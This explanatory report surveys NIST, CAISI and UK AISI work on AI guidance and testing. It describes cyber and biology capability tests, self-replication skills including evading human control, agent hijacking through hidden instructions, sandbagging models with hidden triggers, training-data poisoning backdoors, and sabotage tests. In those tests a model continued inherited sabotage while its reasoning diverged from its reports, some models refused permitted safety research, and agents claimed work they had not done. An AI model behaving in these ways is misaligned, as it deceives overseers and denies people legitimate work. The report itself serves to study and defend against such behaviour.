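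In 2025 NIST revised the guidance so that developers of open models could apply it in proportion to the risk. NIST suggested offering a model through an API first, to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. After publication, developers could collect reports of misuse and work with the websites that host the model. NIST also clarified that protecting the weights is an objective only for models that need protection.

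These changes make the guidance more usable for open developers, but their main problem remains that they can do little after releasing a model. They therefore have to rely more on testing beforehand, and their red teams should assume that an attacker can alter the model. NIST's advice to leave a larger margin of safety when a risk is severe or uncertain also matters more for them. Under the marginal-risk approach, though, a developer could justify publishing a capable model if attackers already had an equally useful one.

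NIST took comments on the 2025 draft of AI 800-1 until 15 March of that year. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the end of the consultation as the latest event, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, still calls the document a second public draft. NIST had listed no final version among the centre's news by late November 2026, so AI 800-1 is still unfinished.

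### AI 800-2 and AI 800-4

In January 2026, CAISI released AI 800-2, which covers benchmark evaluations that software runs and scores automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the main audience as technical staff who evaluate AI systems, whether they work for developers, organisations that deploy AI or independent testers.

The draft groups its practices into three stages: choosing an objective and suitable benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. An evaluator would decide what the score is meant to show before choosing the prompts and setting the computing budget. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't answer every question about a model, but considers them useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

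CAISI based the draft on its work testing models with American companies and on research at NIST and elsewhere. It asked commenters which practices were already established and which were still emerging. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented its researchers' findings on how reliably agents perform. Civil rights groups supported the project in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and hoped to see it expanded. It will be harder to trace what such comments change than it was for AI 800-1, because CAISI does not plan to publish them.

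NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, already refers readers to the draft of AI 800-2 on the extra difficulties of testing agents.

AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI systems after deployment. NIST compiled it from workshops with practitioners and a systematic review of published research. It identifies current practices and unsolved problems, so it is closer to a survey of the field than a set of instructions. It also addresses a weakness in AI 800-1, in which NIST told developers to monitor for misuse but conceded that the best ways to do so "remain in flux".

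### Why NIST turned towards measurement

NIST has shifted its focus from what developers should do about risk to how anyone should test a model. Politics is one possible explanation. The second draft of AI 800-1 cited an executive order by President Biden and appeared five days before he left office. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed NIST to help federal agencies run their own evaluations. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed AI 800-2, AI 800-4 and the statistical report AI 800-3 under that instruction, but not AI 800-1.

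However, the move towards measurement began under Biden, when NIST dropped the risk thresholds and added the appendix on testing. Going further made scientific sense, because a developer can't manage a risk sensibly without a reliable way to measure it. Measurement also suits NIST's existing skills. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another part of the agency's AI work, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations.

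NIST has not said why it left AI 800-1 unfinished. Science and habit explain why it wrote more about measurement, but they don't explain why it left this document unfinished, and neither does a lack of interest in advising developers. In March 2026 CAISI was planning guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and it has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Political priorities are therefore the more likely reason, although the centre's small staff may also have had to choose between projects.

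### Buyers, confidential data and the consortium

CAISI has also tried to get its methods used in government purchasing. It has agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA's AI platform. Companies can ignore a guideline, but they have more reason to care about a test that might affect a federal contract, so CAISI's methods could influence them without any new regulatory power.

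In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data held by different organisations. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) explains that the two will study ways to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. CAISI keeps its PortBench test private, for example, and a developer may be unwilling to hand over its model. A suitable system could produce a score without revealing the test to the developer or the model to CAISI. CAISI also hopes to learn how to measure AI's effects on productivity using real workplace data, and to use the results in voluntary standards.

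NIST's AI consortium is meant to bring in many more organisations. It began in 2024 as the AI Safety Consortium, with about 200 members, and grew to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in 2026 and divided its work among six task groups. One group tests and evaluates AI systems, and another studies how to measure them. The other four cover AI's risks and effects, the biases and weaknesses of generative tools, cards that document AI systems, and chemical and biological security.

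NIST accepts new consortium members with relevant skills on a first-come, first-served basis. This is quick, but it does nothing to balance companies against other interests. The consortium's contribution so far is impossible to judge because NIST has not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

### Britain's statement on best practice

The British government published its advice for developers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), days before the Bletchley Park summit and before UK AISI existed. At the time, the government was encouraging companies to publish their safety policies. UK AISI published a statement on technical best practice in October 2026, after three years of testing. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the statement sets out the practices that developers most urgently need and how the institute will work with industry and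 others to develop them.

The statement is therefore less complete than AI 800-1, which already contains a full set of practices, but it addresses a problem that AI 800-1 leaves out. NIST's guidance is about deliberate misuse of a model, while UK AISI is concerned with risks that arise while a company is still developing a model, including from the model's own behaviour. For example, AI 800-1 doesn't cover an agent that breaks out of a test without being told to, because nobody has misused it.

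UK AISI had studied several of these risks before it wrote the statement. Earlier in 2026 it tested whether agents could escape their sandboxes and whether models would sabotage safety research, and it attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own models. These experiments give it good grounds for its priorities, but they don't by themselves show that a recommended practice would work inside a company, which has different systems and far more agents to watch.

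### How much of the guidance is research?

Guidance counts as an institute's own research only if it contains a new finding or tool that staff produced. Even within the same field, only some recommendations meet that test.

| Recommendation | Main basis | Institute's own research? |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a model through an API before publishing its weights (AI 800-1) | Nobody can recall published weights | No |
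| Protect researchers who report flaws (AI 800-1) | A judgement about incentives | No |
| State whether a score describes one set of questions or all similar ones (AI 800-3) | Statistical analysis of 22 models' results | Yes |
| Give agents large token budgets in hacking tests (UK AISI) | Repeated tests with different budgets | Yes |

None of the seven objectives in AI 800-1 contains an experiment by the American institute, and the 2024 draft came out before the institute published its first test of a model. AI 800-2 is closer to research because CAISI drew on its own evaluations, but practical experience is weaker evidence than an experiment that compares testing methods. The literature review in AI 800-4 synthesizes other people's work, but the workshops could count as research to the extent that they produced information nobody had published.

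CAISI's planned guidelines on agent security could rest on more direct evidence. CAISI staff studied hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. They built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built a system that searches for attacks and improves them by trial and error, then measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. CAISI concluded that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. That result would directly support a guideline to test agents with adaptive attacks.

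Experiments could also test some of the advice that now rests on judgement. For example, researchers could compare how many flaws developers hear about before and after they promise not to sue. But no experiment can determine how much risk a developer should accept. NIST asked developers in 2024 to decide this in advance, then dropped the request from its advice six months later.

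## Tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as taking over a company's network or planning laboratory work with a virus. UK AISI's questions about embezzlement don't count, because they measure whether a model agrees to help rather than whether it is able to. UK AISI's standard cyber tests ran with the developers' filters switched off so that they would measure ability. They also allowed internet access, through which agents acted against real targets in July 2026. UK AISI points out that the public cannot buy the models in that configuration.

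The institutes use four main designs:

| Design | What happens | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | A model answers hundreds of questions | The model knows the subject | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Agent task | An agent solves one self-contained problem with tools | The model has a particular skill | Whether it can combine that skill with others |
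| Simulated environment | An agent works through a long chain of steps in an imitation of a real setting | The model can keep a plan going | Whether it would cope with what the imitation leaves out |
| Human trial | Some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it | The help changes what people achieve | Whether the result holds for newer models or for real criminals |

In expert probing, specialists in hacking and AI work on a task with a model to find out how little human help the model needs to finish it. The AI Security Institute uses this method because its automated tests often fail to show the most a model can do for a skilled attacker.

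### Cyber-attacks

UK AISI's hacking puzzles are agent tasks, and many are now too easy for the best models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The following month, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the model had succeeded on every attempt at the institute's six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert more than eight hours. UK AISI can therefore no longer use those six tasks to measure whether a later model is better.

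Each puzzle also tests a skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many computers. UK AISI built "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network on which it later tested Kimi K3, to measure how well AI agents can do this. The agent starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

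UK AISI counts the steps an agent completes in each attempt, then reports the average and the number of complete attacks. Counting steps lets it compare models that never finish, but a few complete attacks can raise the average misleadingly. The first version of Mythos Preview that it tested averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Three of those ten attempts completed the attack, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6.

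| Model | Results published | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the best models. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and a model that succeeds in six could have one from about 31% to 83%. Chance could therefore explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview. The scores may also be too low, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

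The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so UK AISI couldn't tell how well it would have attacked the industrial ones. Any test with sequential steps has this problem, because an agent that fails one step may never get to try the later ones.

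Kimi K3 appears to be the latest model with a published result on "The Last Ones". In September 2026 UK AISI published simulations with GPT-6 Astra, but these tested whether the model would attack without permission rather than how well it could attack.

"The Last Ones" lacks two defenses of a well-run corporate network, software that watches each computer for intruders and staff who respond to alerts and shut attackers out. An agent can keep trying commands that would set off alerts on a defended network, where the first alert might end the attack. UK AISI therefore limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview, like the one about Kimi K3, to small, weakly defended systems. Adding defenders might also change the ranking of models, since an agent that works slowly and avoids detection could do better than one that tries everything. The institute is planning ranges with monitoring and real-time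 response.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, also calls for tests with active defenders. It describes one model saving time and money by building on another model's earlier break-in. A range that starts every attempt with a fresh network doesn't allow this, so in that respect it may make attacks look harder than they are.

Testing models on a real system avoids the simplifications of a cyber range. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how UK AISI's engineers had leading models look for settings that left the institute's own cloud platform exposed. But this kind of test mainly shows how well models help a defender, and few owners would let an institute test a complete takeover of their network.

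### Chemistry and biology

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains most of what the institute has published about general-purpose models in biology and chemistry. It uses two private question sets, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model's score was 60% higher than theirs, which works out to about 61%.

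UK AISI also has models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, because good answers don't prove that a model can guide someone through an experiment. A grading system that uses two models marks each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means something essential is missing. The institute validated the marking by having some protocols tried in a laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. They have also become up to 90% better than human experts at advising people whose experiments have gone wrong.

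Agents did less well at the longer task of designing plasmids, the small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the necessary sequences in online databases but struggled to put together a complete design.

The best evidence about ordinary users comes from a trial in which non-experts wrote protocols for recreating a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a 54% success rate with a model, which is 2.7 times as high. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the result as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with likelihood.

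Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. According to Transformer, UK AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. UK AISI hopes to release more of these results, which would be stronger evidence than the protocols.

In October 2026 the institute published two studies of specialised biological AI tools, which design or analyse proteins and other molecules. Some developers describe such a tool in a paper but keep the software private, either to sell it or to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild a tool anyway. Researchers from UK AISI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio gave each agent the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. The agent then had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, to build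 a working copy.

The team chose three tools: an unnamed closed-source program for designing molecules; ProteinMPNN, which proposes amino-acid sequences to fit a given protein shape; and RFdiffusion3, the most complex, which generates new protein structures. Four agents each tried to copy each tool three times with each amount of information. Claude Fable 5 refused to take part. The team scored each copy on a single measure, as a percentage of the original's result.

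All four agents matched the molecule designer, with average scores between 99% and 102%. On ProteinMPNN, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% when given the full paper, while the best attempts by the other three agents scored between 82% and 98%. No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on it, but only by building a lookup table of known proteins instead of a tool that generates new ones. Twelve hours may be too short, since RFdiffusion3's own training code scored zero under the same limits. The average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool.

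It's still unclear whether an agent could copy a useful tool that it had never encountered. For the molecule designer, the team measured the share of outputs that were chemically valid. This measure is easy to do well on and doesn't show that the molecules would have any biological effect. The measure for ProteinMPNN was more demanding, but ProteinMPNN's code is public, and an automatic reviewer found signs in 17 of 24 attempts that the agents remembered it. The team also supplied the training data, which an outsider would have to collect.

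Even so, vague papers may not protect developers' tools. Agents averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper, although the difference may be small because the agents remembered the code.

Developers who publish a model's weights sometimes try to make it safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard on models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. The team, which included UK AISI staff, trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good at predicting other proteins.

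Removing viral proteins from the training data had a larger effect on bigger models. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without these proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. They improved 99% as much for other proteins.

Further training on the missing proteins undid the safeguard, restoring almost all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even with the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing filtering in ordinary language models would also cost less than $100, although *Deep Ignorance* (2025) had presented it as more tamper-resistant in those models than safeguards added after training. Neither figure includes the cost of finding the right data, though most of the protein data is public.

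These results are about prediction, and no one has yet worked out how far improved prediction increases the danger. They also depend heavily on one family of viruses, which accounted for about three-quarters of the measured loss in the largest filtered model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering and refusals as less robust against coding agents than some other defences, but recommends keeping them as part of a layered approach.

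### Autonomy

RepliBench, which UK AISI introduced in April 2025, tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. It has four groups of tasks:

- **Obtaining weights:** for example, copying a model's weights to another server despite security measures.
- **Replicating onto compute:** setting up working copies across a network of machines.
- **Obtaining resources:** opening a cloud-computing account, or passing an identity check.
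- **Persistence:** keeping access to the machines and avoiding human control.

UK AISI's *RepliBench* groups its tasks into 20 families but gives the total as 65 in one place and 86 in another. Staff simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where they could.

The best of the seven models tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when given the hardest versions. The score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a lenient measure, because a model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. An agent trying to copy itself in secret might not get ten attempts, because one failure could expose it.

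All the models failed the identity check. They also struggled to set up lasting copies of an agent from scratch and to get past realistic defences around a model's weights. In some failures that had little to do with ability, agents claimed to have finished without doing anything, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

UK AISI reasons that a model that can't do every component task probably can't replicate itself. It doesn't claim that a model that can do them all can replicate itself, since the model might fail to combine the skills. Refusals make even the first inference less certain, because a model that declines a task may be able to do it.

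By the end of 2025, UK AISI had reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% in two years, and that it had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The tests used simplified tasks, and their results are not directly comparable with RepliBench scores. UK AISI's posts up to late October 2026 include no new run of RepliBench. The published RepliBench results cover models from early 2025 or before, which were much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, so these results are no longer good evidence that leading models can't replicate.

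### Why cyber results are more public than biological ones

Between January and late October 2026, UK AISI published at least eight posts mainly about AI and hacking, several of which include scores for named models. It published two posts on chemistry and biology, both on 26 October. Neither measures how much a chatbot knows about dangerous substances.

Ministers' priorities don't seem to explain the difference. The UK government's press release for the *Trends Report*, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, lists cyber, chemistry and biology together as critical to innovation and security.

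Ease of scoring probably explains part of the difference in how cyber and biology results are reported. Software can count the steps an agent completes in an attack on a simulated network, while grading a biology protocol takes a marking scheme and sometimes a laboratory, so cyber results for a new model are likely to be ready sooner. But UK AISI also has biology questions that it can grade automatically, and it keeps those private.

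UK AISI's work with partner agencies gives it a reason to publish cyber results. One partner, the National Cyber Security Centre, advises businesses on security, and businesses that read a warning can install updates or restrict access to their systems. Far fewer organisations could act on a detailed warning about a biological protocol. These partnerships explain UK AISI's openness about cyber better than its silence about biology, since there is no public evidence that an agency asked it to withhold results.

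The best-supported explanation for withholding biological details is that they are too dangerous to publish. UK AISI says it withholds the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse", and it cites the sensitivity of its work in its research agenda. Some of that work may also be classified, but the institute doesn't give this as its reason. Cyber tests can also contain dangerous information. However, a description of the cyber test "The Last Ones" reveals no flaw in any real company's network, and companies can fix software flaws once they know about them.

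Maiwald and colleagues had to weigh this danger when they published their study. They wanted developers to look for better safeguards, so they reported that filtering takes few resources to undo, but they withheld the trained models, the filtered data and the code for undoing the filtering.

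## Research on safeguards, misaligned behaviour and persuasion

A model that could help with an attack, or carry one out on its own, may never do so, and may cause no harm if it does. Researchers therefore separate capability (what a model can do) from propensity (what it tends to do) and impact (what happens to people as a result). For example, a chatbot may be able to write a convincing lie about a politician but refuse most requests to do so, and any lie it does write may not change anyone's vote.

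The same distinction matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an early outline from UK AISI, separates three arguments a developer could make about a danger such as cyber-attacks: the model can't carry them out, it can't do so with its safeguards in place, or it could but reliably won't. The first argument became much harder to make for the best models in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network. Developers of such models have to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour, and UK AISI studies both.

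### Safeguards against misuse

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers judge their safeguards in five steps:

1. State the requirement. A policy that forbids users to carry out cyber-attacks becomes a claim that someone can test: the safeguards must prevent users from doing so with the model. The developer also names the attackers it has in mind.
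2. Describe the safeguards. Some block harmful answers, some keep certain people from using the system at all, and some keep the other two kinds working over time.
3. Gather evidence, for example from red teams and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of it or check it.
4. Plan to repeat the tests, because people keep finding new ways past safeguards.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and show the reasoning to outsiders.

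The fifth step is the hardest, because a developer needs to know how much evidence is enough. UK AISI proposed an answer in May 2025 with Redwood Research, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and MATS, a research training programme. Their paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, describes a safety case for an imaginary developer. Red teams estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to calculate from that estimate how far the extra effort would deter real attackers.

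Suppose an unprotected model would give 20 people a year useful help with an attack. Red teams need three weeks to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates that one attacker in ten would persist that long. The expected number of people who get help falls from 20 to two, and the developer compares this with a limit it set beforehand. If someone later finds a way past the safeguards that takes a day, the estimate rises and the developer has to improve them or change who can use the model.

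Red teams can measure the three weeks, but the result depends just as much on the "one in ten", which is a judgement about criminals. The method also needs a limit set in advance. Four months earlier, NIST had stopped asking developers for one. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* still finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between companies.

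UK AISI's attacks on real safeguards have had clearer effects. Beaumont says its work with developers led to "concrete mitigations", but he doesn't list them, so outsiders don't know which flaws companies repaired or how thoroughly. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that could still get past the best-defended systems.

A university could have written the five steps, and companies already attack their own safeguards. UK AISI's advantage is that it has tested several competitors' safeguards, some of them before release, and can draw on secret knowledge of weapons to judge whether an answer is dangerous. (CAISI has tested the safeguards of Chinese models.)

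### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including on safety. A model that did this work badly on purpose could make later models less safe without anyone noticing. UK AISI funds outside work on such problems through the Alignment Project and also runs its own tests for this behaviour.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round of tests, which covered GPT-5 and three Claude models. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. For instance, it might have to produce training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. The team varied the purpose and method of the research, whether the assistant was working on its own replacement, and whether it worked alone. A second AI model played the user and invented the results of the assistant's commands.

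The team found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few cases, but all the ones people reviewed were false positives. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research, for example when it would make models less likely to report wrongdoing. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request from UK AISI staff to format text describing the scenarios in this study.

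UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) reports a larger round of tests, with 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models. The institute did not detect any model starting sabotage, and the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused.

The institute also added a test in which the sabotage had already begun. Another model wrote the start of a sabotage attempt, and the model under test received it as its own earlier work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview carried on with it, its private reasoning didn't match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A company that read only Mythos Preview's reports to users could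 miss much of this behaviour. The behaviour may be rare in practice, because a model must first inherit work that has already gone wrong, but that could happen where several models share a project.

A model that showed no spontaneous sabotage in these tests could still have a sabotage rate above zero. If the institute had run each of the 297 scenarios once, independently, a model with a true rate of 0.5% would have had about a 23% chance of producing no cases. Over 10,000 similar tasks, that model would commit about 50 acts of sabotage on average.

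A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. In the first round, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but UK AISI couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 didn't suspect a test. In the April 2026 round, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

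The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests by their sensitive subject matter, apparently not by the simulated workplace. When the first team ran ordinary coding tasks in that workplace, the best model could tell the results from records of UK AISI staff's real work only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Souly and colleagues argue that the models' suspicion matters less than it seems, because a model would be just as suspicious if a company really gave it such a task. That argument is reasonable as long as real tasks resemble the test ones, but it doesn't cover a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, a possibility the team acknowledges.

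A company could have run these tests. UK AISI built its simulation on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, and used an Anthropic model to play the user. Anthropic has run its own simulations of misbehaviour on 14 models from six developers. UK AISI added an interpretation of the evidence by people who don't work for the developer. They had access to unreleased models and the Claude models' full reasoning, which a university would have struggled to get.

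### Catching deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it conceals its true ability during a test. Sandbagging would make a dangerous model look safe in the capability tests that governments rely on. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see whether testers would notice it. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to perform below their ability. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones.

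The two sandbagging models performed well only when the prompt contained a hidden signal, which let the red team prove that the models had the ability. One, Cedar, otherwise imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and only when its tool list had the usual four-space indentation. The three harmless models included decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

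In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of working time but could not train the models. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could train the models. It correctly flagged Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but became less suspicious of Oak. It therefore judged two of the five correctly, while tossing a coin would average two and a half.

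UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* divides the ten methods that the researchers tried during and after the game into three groups:

| Type of method | What testers need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and trying special prompts | The model's answers | Could not reliably tell sandbagging models from harmless ones |
| Looking for signs of deception in internal calculations | The model's weights | Promising, but harmless habits caused false alarms |
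| Training the model on correct answers | Permission to train it | Restored full ability with one example from the same test, but sometimes improved harmless models too |

Training a model on an example from the same test lets testers remove sandbagging without knowing whether it was there. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles, but later analysis suggested that it would have exposed Oak, which could have improved the team's score. The method is less useful for open-ended work, where a perfect answer is hard to write.

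With only one blue team and so few models, the study can't provide a reliable detection rate. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform. A model that had to reason about when to underperform might leave clues in its chain of thought, or it might resist the training that worked here.

*White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that staff also searched the institute's past test runs and found no evidence of sandbagging. However, they looked for overt signs, and Cedar shows that a model can sandbag without leaving any.

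This study depended least on government. The team used open-weight models and included staff from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a non-profit, so a well-equipped university group could have done the same work. UK AISI's experience of testing to a deadline probably made the time limits more realistic. The result also gives UK AISI a specific reason to ask developers for deeper access, because the methods that showed promise require more access than outside testers usually get.

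### Data poisoning

Outsiders can also influence how a model behaves, because developers train models on text from the public internet, where an attacker can publish documents designed to teach a model bad behaviour. This is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model.

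Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether poisoning a larger model takes more documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

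The finding may not apply to frontier models, which are much larger than the ones tested, and producing gibberish is fairly harmless. In separate experiments, the team taught existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But the team did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

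Newer studies have mixed results. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used poisoned text to make models favour one name over another. After later training, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while a 1.3-billion-parameter model kept under 15%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that planted behaviour could survive the full training process in small models, but the poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter models.

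Publishing such a result could encourage attackers. Anthropic argues that publishing helps defenders more, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training data, and developers can inspect the data afterwards.

UK AISI did only part of the 2025 study in-house. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the main experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. A company could therefore have done this expensive part alone, though few universities could have afforded it. UK AISI's Alexandra Souly designed and ran most of the smaller follow-up experiments. The idea came from earlier tests by her colleague Xander Davies and by Ed Chapman of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The government also provided time on public supercomputers.

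### Persuasion

UK AISI's Human Influence team studies how AI affects people. Some of its work examines how AI systems tend to behave. In 2026, for example, UK AISI published a test, conducted in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. Measuring how that behaviour affects people requires experiments with human participants.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), included three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. The models' training and instructions affected persuasiveness more than their size or the tailoring of arguments to each person, the two factors many people had feared. Extra training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and different prompts increased it by up to 27%. These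 are relative increases. If an ordinary model moved opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would make that about 12.

These methods made the models more persuasive by getting them to use more information in their arguments. The team checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the same methods also made the models less accurate. A campaign that trained a model only to persuade people might therefore spread more falsehoods, even if it never asked the model to lie.

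*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) tested AI's persuasiveness against that of ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the debaters. The conversations were all in text, which may have disadvantaged the debaters, who train to speak. But political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters, so text is a realistic setting.

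Neither study shows how AI would affect an election. That depends on how many voters would talk to a persuasive model, how long the effect would last and what the other side would do.

Universities could have done much of this research, and the *Science* team included academics from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. UK AISI probably made it easier to run a study with so many participants and specially trained models. A company could have matched that scale, but readers would have had more reason to doubt its findings about its own product. A government that studies how to change citizens' political opinions also invites suspicion, so it matters that UK AISI worked with outside academics and published the results.

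## Keeping dangerous tests contained

Containment means keeping a test's effects inside the environment its testers set up. UK AISI's Sandboxing Toolkit helps with this, but even a secure sandbox can leave an agent connected to the internet. An agent can also learn things its testers meant to hide. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

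Containing a test makes it less realistic. A human attacker can run programs, download software and look things up online, and may have found a way past a model's safeguards. A test that denies an agent these things can understate how much it would help such an attacker. But hacking tools and internet access also let an agent attack real systems, and switching off the developer's filters removes something that might have stopped it. UK AISI's cyber tests in the summer of 2026 combined hacking tools, internet access and disabled filters. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and later admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

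### The incident of July 2026

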